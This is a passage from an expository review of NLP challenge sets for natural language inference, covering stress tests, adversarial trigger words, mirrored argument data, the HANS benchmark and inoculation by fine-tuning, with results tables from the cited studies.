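| One word replaced by its antonym | "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story" | 16.2% |

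People coped much better. Annotators' labels matched the official ones 91% of the time when "and true is true" was added after the hypothesis, and 85% of the time when the five tautologies were added after the premise. People agree about as often on ordinary MNLI pairs, so the odd phrasing doesn't seem to confuse them much.

The kinds of error are more informative than the scores. The negation test was meant to exploit the link between "not" and contradiction, but false contradictions didn't increase. Instead, the models gave more false "neutral" answers, as they did when the added phrase was "and true is true", which contains no negation. With that phrase, false neutrals made up 74% to 86% of the errors of five of the six models, up from 33% to 39% on unaltered pairs. Naik and colleagues conclude that the extra words caused errors mainly by making the two sentences less alike, which would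 mean that the negation test mostly exposed a different heuristic from the one it was built to expose.

The antonym test produced the opposite error. The two sentences in each pair are almost identical and the right answer is contradiction, but about 86% of the wrong answers were "entailment". So the models leaned towards entailment when the sentences looked alike and towards neutral when they didn't, regardless of what they meant. General confusion would not explain why the errors changed with the sentences' similarity. Some of the test's official labels are doubtful, since at least two of three annotators accepted the label for only 86 of 100 sampled pairs.

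The models can't simply have been checking whether the hypothesis's words occur in the premise, because accuracy fell by almost 18 points when the premise was lengthened, which removes none of those words. All six models turned each sentence into a single list of numbers before comparing the two, so repeating "true is true" five times may have made the lists less similar. The phrase was also unfamiliar to the models, and Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning on about 100 examples with either tautology added after the hypothesis recovered most of the lost accuracy.

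Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, avoided strange phrases. They took premises from SNLI's training data and replaced one word, or occasionally a short phrase, to make each hypothesis. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar", which counts as a contradiction under SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same event. Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training data. The final set has 8,193 pairs, each checked by three crowd workers. People find these pairs easier than those in SNLI's own test set, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7%.

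Models trained on SNLI found them harder:

| Model | SNLI test set | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM (ESIM with word relations from WordNet) | 88.6% | 83.5% |

Word overlap alone does not explain these results. Nearly every word matches in each pair, so a model that relied only on overlap would always answer "entailment" and score just 12%, the share of pairs that are entailments. The models did far better than that, and their accuracy depended on which words had changed. ESIM correctly labelled 99.7% of the pairs with a synonym, where overlap gives the right answer. It also correctly labelled 96.1% of the pairs that differed in a colour, but only 25.4% of those that differed in a country and 3.3% of those that differed in a planet.

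Much of the difference comes from what the model had seen in training. ESIM was right 40.2% of the time when no contradictory training pair had the original word in its premise and the replacement in its hypothesis. Its accuracy was 70.6% with one to four such pairs and 98.5% with 100 or more. ESIM seems to have learned separately that red excludes blue and that five excludes seven, and to have relied on the similarity of the sentences when it hadn't learned about the words involved. KIM's much higher score fits this explanation. The failures therefore show a gap in knowledge as well as a heuristic, and a person who had never heard of Mars or Venus might make the same mistake.

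The set is also unbalanced, since 7,164 of its examples are contradictions. A model that always answered "contradiction" would score 87%, higher than any model in the table. Glockner and colleagues therefore advise against using the set for training or as a main test of NLI. A low score still reveals a real weakness, even though a high score means little by itself.

### Words that push any input towards one label

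Naik et al. and Glockner et al. chose their edits by thinking about what might fool a model. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng et al. (2019) instead used a program to search for a "trigger", a single word that would push a model towards a chosen label when placed in front of any SNLI hypothesis.

The search starts with the word "the" in front of every hypothesis. Inside the network, each word is an embedding, a list of numbers. The program calculates the loss for the label it wants the model to give, averaged over a batch of examples, and the gradient of that loss, which shows how the loss would change if each number in the embedding changed slightly. It can then estimate the effect of swapping in any other word without running the model again:

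estimated change in loss = (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The program takes the forty words with the best estimates, tries each on the model, and keeps the one that lowers the loss most. It then repeats this with new batches.

The results for DAM on pairs whose correct label was entailment were extreme:

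| Word in front of the hypothesis | Answers "contradiction" | Answers "neutral" | Answers "entailment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96% | 8.58% | 89.46% |
| nobody | 99.43% | 0.42% | 0.15% |
| never | 95.90% | 3.03% | 1.07% |
| sad | 5.31% | 94.19% | 0.50% |
| championship | 1.54% | 98.40% | 0.06% |

The program used DAM and ESIM together to find the trigger word "nobody". The word also cut the accuracy of a third model, a version of DAM with different embeddings that was not used in the search, from 90.88% to 0.50% on entailment pairs. The trigger therefore exploits a heuristic that more than one network uses, probably because all three learned from the same data.

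Wallace and colleagues then compared the triggers with SNLI's artefacts, ranking every word by its mutual information with each label. All ten of the words they list as pushing models towards contradiction were in the top 3% for that label, and "nobody" ranked first. The search for triggers used only the models' responses, not these rankings, but it found largely the same words as a count of the training data.

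Wallace and colleagues also tested the link in reverse by putting three words with high rankings for contradiction in front of entailed hypotheses. DAM's accuracy on these pairs fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". This goes further than a partial-input baseline because adding the word changed the answers of a model that had both sentences.

But the new answer may not be wrong. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (Verma and Agarwal, 2024) gives an example in which a woman in a purple shirt is buying food from a street vendor. The altered hypothesis is "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside". This is ungrammatical, but a reader might well take "nobody" as a denial, which would make "contradiction" a reasonable answer. Other triggers have the same problem. "Sad" adds a detail that the premise doesn't mention, which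 is a reason to answer "neutral", and "naked" conflicts with the purple shirt.

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, tried to measure how much this matters in fact checking. The task resembles NLI in that a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. The most effective triggers were often negations such as "nothing" and "nowhere". On supported claims, triggers chosen to make the model answer "refutes" cut a RoBERTa model's F1 from 0.938 to 0.060. When the search also favoured words that kept the claim's meaning, as judged by a second model, F1 fell only to 0.702.

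Most of the original drop therefore came from words that may have changed the right answer. The comparison probably overstates the problem a little, because a search with two goals has fewer words to choose from and would find weaker triggers anyway. Even so, a fall from 0.938 to 0.702 is large.

Another concern is that any added word might lower a model's accuracy. Verma and Agarwal checked this on ELECTRA-small, which they trained on SNLI and tested with triggers found on ESIM. On entailment pairs, accuracy was 90.2% without an added word, 71.2% with random words and 25.8% with triggers. Random words therefore account for almost a third of the loss seen with triggers. On neutral pairs, random words lowered accuracy only slightly, from 86.7% to 84.0%, while triggers again cut it to 25.8%.

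These results suggest giving less weight to "nobody", despite its very high score, and more to words like "tv". Unlike "nobody", "tv" doesn't negate anything, and it has no obvious bearing on whether a woman bought food, yet adding it ruined DAM's accuracy on entailment pairs. Together with the random-word control, this is good evidence that the models used the artefacts. They may also have used other information, since a word that overrides the rest of a sentence when inserted may have less influence when it occurs naturally.

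The triggers mostly failed on contradiction pairs. The best ones lowered the three models' accuracy on them by only 8 to 19 points on average, and Verma and Agarwal found a drop of about 7 points. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models answer "entailment" when the two sentences share most of their words, and adding one fixed word can't increase the overlap for every pair. Verma and Agarwal attribute the small drop to giveaway words that many contradictions already contain, which outweigh the added one. Both explanations could be true, but the first covers only why models rarely switched to "entailment", while the second could also explain why they rarely switched to "neutral".

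### Balancing the clue

Another approach is to leave the clue in the data but make it useless. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, did this with a dataset of short arguments. Each argument has a claim, a reason for it and two candidate "warrants", or unstated assumptions, only one of which makes the reason support the claim. For example, one argument claims that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do.

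In the best of Niven and Kao's 20 training runs, BERT scored 77% after training on only 1,210 examples, close to the 79.8% average of people without training in the task. It scored this well although the task looks difficult, since it takes some knowledge of monopolies and search engines. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, reports that a simple language model did no better than guessing on the test set, and concludes that looking at words and phrases is not enough to solve the task.

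Niven and Kao first hid the claim and the reason, leaving only the two warrants. BERT's best run still scored 71%, although there was no longer an argument to complete. One clue was the word "not", which occurs in just one of the two warrants in 64% of all examples. That warrant is the right one in 61% of those cases overall but only 52% on the test set, so a model that always picked it and guessed on the remaining examples would score about 52% there. BERT must have combined many weaker clues, possibly including common words such as "is" and "are".

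They also tried to account for the last six points. Adding the reason to the warrants raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim raised it by two, which brings the total to 77%. This sum is not very convincing because it combines the best results from separate sets of runs, and the median run got worse when BERT received the reason or the claim as well as the warrants.

The balanced dataset is much better evidence. Niven and Kao gave every example a mirror image, in which they negated the claim and left the reason and the two warrants alone. The warrant that was wrong is now right:

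| | Claim | Right warrant | Wrong warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Other search engines don't redirect to Google | Other search engines all redirect to Google |
| Mirror image | Google is a harmful monopoly | Other search engines all redirect to Google | Other search engines don't redirect to Google |

Each warrant is now right in one version and wrong in the other, so its wording alone can't indicate the answer. A model that uses only the warrants will make the same choice in both versions and be right in exactly one of them. If it got 70% of the originals right, it would get 30% of the altered versions right, for an average of 50%. A model that follows the argument would switch warrants when the claim changes and could score well on both.

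BERT's best run on the balanced test set scored 53%, and its mean and median were both about 50%. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That conclusion is fair for this small training set, but the result doesn't show what the same network could learn from better examples.

The balanced score also doesn't show which features of the warrants BERT used. Mirroring cancels everything that makes one warrant more attractive than the other, including whether it is true. For example, it is true that other search engines don't redirect to Google, but a model that always chose the more believable warrant would also drop to 50%. That model would be using some knowledge of the world without following the argument.

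Mirroring also can't remove clues that depend on the claim and the warrant together. When Niven and Kao included mirrored examples in the training data, BERT again scored above chance, which they attribute to word patterns across claims and warrants. They avoided this in the main experiment by training on the original examples and using the mirrored ones only for validation and testing.

Niven and Kao wanted the balanced version to become the standard, but the original is still used. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 46 argumentation tasks for large language models, cites the original dataset as the source of its task of choosing between two warrants. A model that is only prompted is less likely to exploit the clues in that dataset because it hasn't been trained on them. But a score on the original examples alone can't show whether the model would switch warrants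 if the claim were reversed.

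## What does the HANS benchmark test, and what did it find?

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a challenge set of 30,000 sentence pairs that tests whether NLI models treat shared words as proof of entailment. It targets particular clues, unlike Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments. McCoy and colleagues specified three rules they expected models to follow, then generated pairs for which each rule is known to give the wrong answer.

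### Three rules, one inside another

All three rules lead to the answer "entailment":

| Heuristic | The premise entails … | Pair where the rule works | Pair where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made of its words | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" and "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced" |
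| Constituent | any complete branch of its parse tree | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" and "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept" |

A parse tree is a diagram of how words combine into phrases and phrases into clauses, and a constituent is one complete branch of it. "The actor slept" is a constituent of the last premise because it is the whole clause after "if". "The lawyer danced" is not a constituent of "The senator near the lawyer danced", because "the lawyer" is part of the phrase "near the lawyer" and the subject of "danced" is the senator.

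The rules are nested, because every constituent of the premise is an unbroken run of words, and every such run consists of words from the premise. A model that follows the overlap rule will therefore answer "entailment" for every pair in HANS, while one that follows only the constituent rule will do so for a third of them and may get the rest right.

### Thirty templates

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One template for the subsequence heuristic pairs "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with "The [noun 2] [verb]", as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". A program generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. Half of the pairs are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

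Because the rules are nested, the researchers had to keep the three groups apart. In the overlap group, the hypothesis is never an unbroken run of the premise's words, and in the subsequence group it is never a constituent. Each group also poses a different kind of difficulty:

- In the overlap group, the answer depends on who did what to whom.
- The subsequence group includes sentences that also mislead human readers, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", where the doctors at first seem to be the people whom the actors presented.
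- In the constituent group, the answer usually turns on a single word. "Certainly the lawyers resigned" entails that they resigned, while "Probably the lawyers resigned" does not.

Two controls make the test fairer. For the first, the researchers chose nouns and verbs that make sense together in either order, as in "The actor paid the judge" and "The judge paid the actor". If a pair instead went from "The student read the book" to "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis as absurd without looking at the premise.

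The second control is for grammar that may be missing from a model's training data. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but seeing this requires knowing that a whole clause can follow "believed". The researchers therefore used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each construction the templates need.

### From three labels to two

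MNLI has three labels, but HANS has only "entailment" and "non-entailment", because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, given the premise "The actor was helped by the judge", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" could be neutral, since they may have helped each other. It could also be a contradiction, since someone who says the premise seems to imply that the help went one way.

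To score a model trained on MNLI, McCoy and colleagues took its most probable label and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment". They could instead have added the probabilities of "neutral" and "contradiction". If a model gives entailment 0.40, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.25, the first method yields "entailment" and the second "non-entailment". In practice the choice made little difference, since the models nearly always gave one label more than half of the probability. Merging the two labels before training also gave similar results.

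The merger affects chance accuracy for each label. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) point out in *Generalization in NLI* that a model picking at random among three labels will lean towards "non-entailment". It would get a third of the entailed pairs and two-thirds of the non-entailed pairs right, which still averages 50%.

### Why the designers expected models to fail

McCoy and colleagues searched MNLI's training data for pairs that fit each rule and counted how often the rule gave the correct label:

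| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

Each row includes the rows below it. Subtracting the last row from the one above leaves the pairs in which the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise but not a constituent. The 392,702 training pairs include 270 of this kind that support the heuristic and only 14 that, like "The senator near the lawyer danced", contradict it.

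A second rule, about negation, can account for 133 of the 261 pairs that contradict the overlap rule. The other 128 need some other explanation. In one of the clearer examples, the premise is "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis is "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) report a higher count in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, presumably because they matched words more loosely. They found 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI whose hypotheses contain only words from the premise, which is still fewer than one training pair in 500.

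The designers' second reason concerned how models represent sentences. The overlap rule should suit DAM, which ignores word order. The subsequence rule fits ESIM, which reads words in sequence, and the constituent rule fits SPINN, which builds up each sentence along its parse tree. McCoy and colleagues trained these three models and BERT on MNLI, then tested them on HANS.

### What the four models did

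| Model | MNLI | Entailed pairs: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Non-entailed pairs: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

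All four models answered "entailment" almost every time. They were nearly perfect when that was right, and mostly below 10% when it was wrong.

The results showed only weak signs of the predicted match between architectures and rules. Every model failed on all three groups, which makes sense because the rules are nested, so following the overlap rule alone would cause errors on all three. SPINN did somewhat better than DAM and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent groups. Its parse trees may have helped, because words like "the lawyer danced" in the senator's sentence do not form a unit in its input. SPINN also made slightly more mistakes on entailed constituents, which suggests that it relied a little less on the rule.

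BERT did worse on subsequences than on constituents, although every constituent is also a subsequence. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the particular subsequence templates may be harder, or that BERT may follow the subsequence rule but make exceptions for some constituents. The training data give some support to the second explanation, since MNLI has 58 pairs that could teach exceptions for constituents and only 14 that could do so for other subsequences.

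### Why a score near zero says more than a score of 50%

DAM, ESIM and SPINN averaged about 50% on HANS, and BERT about 55%. These averages are close to chance, but ESIM was not guessing. It got 99% of the entailed pairs right and 1% of the others, whereas a guessing model would get about half of each right (or a third and two-thirds, if it guessed among three labels).

To score 1% on the non-entailed pairs, a model must respond consistently to something in the input that points to the wrong answer. Odd sentences, unfamiliar vocabulary or mastery of only half the templates could explain a score near 50%, but not one of 1%. The researchers had also predicted which wrong answer the model would give.

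Scores near zero show only that the models favoured "entailment" on these pairs. Shared words are the most likely reason, but every pair in HANS has complete word overlap, so there are no pairs with less overlap for comparison. A model that answered "entailment" for any short, plain sentence would get the same scores. The antonym stress test of Naik and colleagues makes this second explanation less likely, because it used ordinary MNLI sentences and models also mostly answered "entailment" when the two sentences were nearly identical.

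### Where BERT did better

BERT's few successes were concentrated in certain templates:

| Non-entailed pair | BERT's accuracy | BERT's accuracy on the matching entailed template |
|---|---|---|
| "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" and "The doctor resigned" | 49% | 100% |
| "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor" | 39% | 77% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager" | 25% | 100% |
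| "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" and "The lawyer saw the banker" | 22% | 99% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 100% |
| "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge" | 0% | no matching template |
| "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced" | 0% | 100% |

The last column matters because a model can score higher on non-entailed pairs just by answering "non-entailment" more often. With conjunctions, BERT gave that answer for 39% of non-entailed pairs, but also for 23% of entailed ones. Much of the 39% therefore looks like a general tendency to answer "non-entailment" for sentences with "and". The 49% for clauses under "if" and similar words is better evidence of some understanding, since BERT correctly labelled every entailed clause under words like "because".

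That understanding was narrow, though. BERT often recognised that "If the doctor resigned" leaves open whether the doctor resigned, but never that the sentence also leaves open whether the lawyer danced. It also failed completely on swapped subjects and objects and on passives, such as the judge and actor example.

### How people did

A challenge set is only useful if careful readers can solve it. McCoy and colleagues divided HANS into 114 finer categories, for example one for each verb that can introduce a clause, and drew 20 pairs from each. They paid 200 workers on Mechanical Turk to judge 57 pairs each, along with ten very easy control items. More than half missed at least one control item, and the researchers discarded their answers. The remaining 95 were right 76% of the time. Three linguists who didn't know about the project, each judging one pair per category, averaged 97%.

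The linguists' score shows that few of the labels are wrong and few of the pairs unsolvable. The crowd workers' score shows that HANS is hard for people in a hurry, since workers from the same marketplace had scored 92% on MNLI pairs. But difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' results. The workers did about equally well on both kinds of pair, getting 75% of the entailed pairs right and 77% of the others, whereas BERT got about 97% of the entailed pairs right and 12% of the others.

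The balance in the workers' errors makes it unlikely that the overlap rule caused most of them, but people may sometimes use such a rule. In one reading experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" answered yes when asked whether Jerry had played the violin. Some of the subsequence templates can lead to the same mistake.

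### Limits of the design

The 30,000 sentence pairs in HANS are built from 30 templates and reuse a small set of nouns, such as "judge", "actor", "senator" and "tourist". A model that misreads one template will probably misread most of the 1,000 pairs made from it, so the number of independent tests is closer to 30 than to 30,000. Some of the sentences are also unnatural, such as "The judge by the actor stopped the banker".

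The sentences in HANS are also simple. Tu and colleagues compared HANS with PAWS, a set of question pairs that use the same words with different meanings. The longer sentence of each pair averaged 9.2 words in HANS and 20.7 in PAWS. Models they trained directly on HANS examples quickly reached 100%, so a high score means little for a model that has seen the templates.

HANS also has the same number of examples for each template, so a sentence like "The senators paid in the office danced" counts as much as a plain passive, though it is rarer in ordinary English. BERT's 12% accuracy on non-entailed pairs therefore doesn't estimate how often it would go wrong on real text with high word overlap.

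HANS uses only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, which hides some errors. A model that labels a clear contradiction "neutral" is marked correct, and a model that answers "neutral" to everything scores 50%, the same as one that always answers "entailment". An overall score is therefore hard to interpret without separate scores for the entailment and non-entailment examples.

The most important limit of HANS is that it measures only a model's answers, not the computation behind them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) fine-tuned three encoders on MNLI and then examined the vector each encoder passes to its final layer. BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs was 32.4%. But a new linear classifier, trained on BERT's vectors for HANS pairs with the encoder unchanged, separated entailed from non-entailed pairs with 95.6% accuracy. The same procedure with shuffled labels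 gave about 56%.

Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that the encoder has the knowledge it needs and that the final layer draws its decision boundaries in the wrong place. The first claim is probably too strong, because the new classifier learned from labelled HANS pairs, and with so few templates it could do well largely by recognising a pair's template. The experiment does show that the encoder represents more than word overlap, since otherwise entailed and non-entailed pairs would look alike to the classifier. A wrong label on HANS is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost information about sentence structure.

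Delbari and Pilehvar also tested the overlap explanation directly by removing pairs from MNLI until the three labels were equally common at every level of word overlap, then training BERT on the rest. Accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs rose from 32.4% to 48.8%, but accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 97.7% to 79.1%, so overall accuracy fell from 65.0% to 63.9%. They take this as evidence that overlap was not the main cause of the errors.

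Balancing the data reduced the share of HANS pairs that BERT labelled "entailment" from about 83% to about 65%. This could also mean that BERT came to rely less on shared words, as the overlap explanation predicts, but didn't learn to tell entailment from non-entailment.

### Scores since 2019

Researchers have since tested larger and newer models on HANS, in quite different set-ups. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned encoders on MNLI for up to 20 passes through the data, instead of the usual three or four. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned much larger language models on only 128 examples. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, prompted GPT-4o to say whether the hypothesis logically follows from the premise.

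| Model | Set-up | HANS accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Fine-tuned on all of MNLI | 62.5% | Tu and colleagues |
| BERT-large | Fine-tuned on all of MNLI | 71.4% | Tu and colleagues |
| RoBERTa-large | Fine-tuned on all of MNLI | 77.1% | Tu and colleagues |
| OPT 30B | Fine-tuned on 128 MNLI pairs | 59.3% | Boglioni and colleagues |
| OLMo2 32B | Fine-tuned on 128 MNLI pairs | 61.5% | Boglioni and colleagues |
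| OLMo2 32B | Fine-tuned on 128 SNLI pairs | 66.7% | Boglioni and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Prompted, no solved examples | 82% | Min and colleagues |

Results from older encoder models show that more pre-training and larger networks improved accuracy on the non-entailed pairs, even when the fine-tuning data stayed the same. In Delbari and Pilehvar's tests, accuracy on those pairs was 9.6% for DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), 32.4% for BERT and 50.1% for RoBERTa, while all three scored at least 97% on entailed pairs. RoBERTa had learned to reject some kinds of false entailment but still accepted others. Guessing can't explain its 50.1%, because a guessing model could not also score 98.7% on the entailed pairs.

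HANS scores for BERT-base vary a lot between papers. Min and colleagues report 52%, and Delbari and Pilehvar report 65.0%. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on a method for finding shortcuts, reports 52.4% overall and 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap pairs. The gap comes partly from the length of fine-tuning and partly from chance differences between training runs, so a small difference between two papers' HANS scores means very little.

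Size alone did not solve the problem for the models that Boglioni and colleagues tested. OLMo2 32B has roughly a hundred times as many parameters as BERT-large. After training on 128 SNLI pairs, it labelled 98.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly but scored only 66.7% on HANS. These models may have failed for a different reason than BERT did. At MNLI's rate, 128 training pairs would contain on average less than one with complete word overlap, so the models had almost no chance to learn the rule from such pairs. They may have learned it in pre-training or from pairs with partial overlap, or they may have failed in some other way that an overall score can't show.

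*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models without instruction training, the largest with 405 billion parameters. The models did poorly on HANS when the prompt contained no solved examples and much better with even one. A single example can hardly teach English syntax, so the low scores probably came largely from not understanding the task. GPT-4o, which has had instruction training, scored 82% both with no examples and with five.

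GPT-4o's 82% accuracy is better than the crowd workers' 76% but well short of the linguists' 97%. The published figures don't split it by label, but another experiment by Min and colleagues hints at GPT-4o's errors. When they added to each prompt a graph of each sentence's meaning, showing who did what to whom, accuracy rose to 87% and GPT-4o answered "no" 1,759 more times. Accuracy could rise that much only if nearly all of the extra "no" answers were correct. So from the sentences alone, GPT-4o must have wrongly accepted at least about a tenth of the non-entailed pairs. The heuristics predict this error, though it was far more common in BERT.

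HANS has been public since 2019, so later models may have seen its sentences during pre-training. Madaan and colleagues found almost no eight-token sequences shared between HANS and the pre-training data of two models they had trained themselves. Boglioni and colleagues ran similar checks on their models, and most were inconclusive. GPT-4o's training data are not public, so outsiders cannot check them for overlap with HANS. The model also dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of how the much stronger models of 2026 would perform.

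## Does a failure come from the data, the model or chance?

A model may fail on a challenge set because its training data gave it too little reason to drop a heuristic, because the network cannot learn the right rule, or because one training run happened to turn out badly. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. Researchers can separate the three explanations by changing one thing at a time:

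| Explanation | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Add or remove training examples that contradict the heuristic | The failure shrinks or grows |
| Model | Train the network on examples from the challenge set | The failure persists |
| Chance | Repeat the training with new random choices | Some runs fail and others don't |

More than one explanation can be true. If the data fit several rules about equally well, chance may decide which one a network learns.

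Some failures come from the model's design. DAM ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "The doctor visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctor". When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training data, DAM still did poorly wherever word order mattered, while ESIM, SPINN and BERT did very well. They attributed BERT's earlier failures mostly to MNLI. They cite evidence that BERT can match verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. Yet BERT trained on MNLI alone always failed when the subject and object were swapped, so it had apparently not learned from MNLI how to use that knowledge for inference.

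### Training on a few challenge examples

Liu and colleagues developed a general test called inoculation by fine-tuning. They took models trained on the original dataset, continued training them on at most 1,000 challenge examples, and tested them on new examples of both the original and challenge kinds. They compared the results with the original gap between a model's scores on the ordinary test and the challenge set.

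If the gap closes and the ordinary score holds, Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of variety in the original data. This happened with the stress tests that add "and true is true" or "and false is not true" to the hypothesis. ESIM needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training data, to close over 90% of the gap on each test. The network therefore had no deep difficulty with such sentences, but it may still have judged pairs by their similarity, since it could close the gap just by learning to ignore the added phrase.

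If neither score changes much, they blame the model. In the spelling test, one premise is "I have done what you asked" and its hypothesis is "I have disobeyed your ordets". Neither ESIM nor DAM improved much with training. A version of ESIM that also read words letter by letter did no better, so the lack of an entry for "ordets" was not the only problem. Still, 1,000 examples can cover only a small share of possible misspellings, so calling this a fundamental weakness seems too strong. The models also didn't adapt to the test with five tautologies after the premise, but ESIM had initially lost only 2.5 points on it.

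If the ordinary score falls, the challenge set probably conflicts with the original data in some way. On the numerical reasoning test, ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and DAM with 750, but both became substantially worse at MNLI. It is hard to believe that a network learned arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs. Liu and colleagues found that three rules, applied in order, label 82% of the test correctly without any arithmetic:

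| Rule | Pairs covered | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than": contradiction | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| The hypothesis contains one of these phrases: neutral | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| Only the premise contains one: entailment | 3,697 | 2,466 |
| Total | 7,596 | 6,233 |

The three labels are equally common in this test, so guessing would score 33%. The rules don't hold in MNLI, which would explain why learning them lowered the ordinary score.

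In the paper's own example, the premise is that Tim has 350 pounds of cement and the hypothesis is that he has less than 750. This is an entailment, but the second rule as published labels it neutral. The description probably swaps the premise and hypothesis, since knowing that Tim has less than 750 pounds leaves open whether he has 350. The 82% would be the same either way.

The distractor sentences added to SQuAD gave a similar result. After training on 400 examples with distractors, a BiDAF network closed more than 60% of the gap between its ordinary and adversarial scores, but its ordinary score fell by about 7%. The distractor was always the last sentence of the paragraph, so the network had probably learned to ignore last sentences, including those that contain the answer.

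Inoculation gives clearer evidence when it fails than when it succeeds. If it closes the performance gap, this shows that the network could learn to pass the test, but it may have done so with a new shortcut. The method is also uninformative when nearly all the challenge examples have the same label, as in the antonym test, because a model can succeed by always giving that label.

### Removing the counterexamples

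Inoculation adds examples that a model's training data lacked. Tu and colleagues instead removed examples, to test whether pre-trained models owe their better HANS scores to the few counterexamples in MNLI. They ranked the non-entailed training pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, then removed more and more of them, starting with the highest overlap. As a control, they removed the same number of training pairs at random.

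HANS accuracy fell as more of the counterexamples were removed from the training data, while removing examples at random did no such harm. Once the removed counterexamples made up 6.4% of the data, most of the pre-trained models scored close to 50%, no better than networks without pre-training. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others. Because the counterexamples were all non-entailed pairs, removing them also made entailment more common in the training data, but only by about two percentage points, which seems too little to explain the fall.

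BERT scored 62.5% on HANS with pre-training and 49.9% without it. Most of this advantage disappeared when the counterexamples were removed from the training data, which suggests that pre-training alone had not taught BERT enough grammar to reject the overlap rule. Tu and colleagues conclude that pre-training helps a model learn from rare examples but doesn't let it handle patterns it has never seen.

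Other results in the paper fit this account. About 85% of the pairs with complete overlap belong to HANS's lexical overlap group, and BERT scored higher on that group (75.8%) than on constituents (59.1%) or subsequences (52.7%), counting entailed and non-entailed pairs together. BERT also learned the counterexamples late. Its accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth.

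Some patterns need many more examples than others. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on 11,990 PAWS question pairs, the models struggled to reach 90% accuracy, although the same number of HANS examples was enough for 100%. A number of counterexamples that is enough for HANS's short templates may therefore be too small for longer natural sentences.

Tu and colleagues count 727 counterexamples with complete overlap in MNLI, while McCoy and colleagues count 261. Looser word matching is one possible reason for the difference, and the choice of labels is another. Tu and colleagues say they include both neutral and contradiction pairs, but McCoy and colleagues don't specify whether they include neutral pairs, and leaving these out would lower their count. Neither group describes how it treated capital letters, punctuation or repeated words, so the cause remains uncertain.

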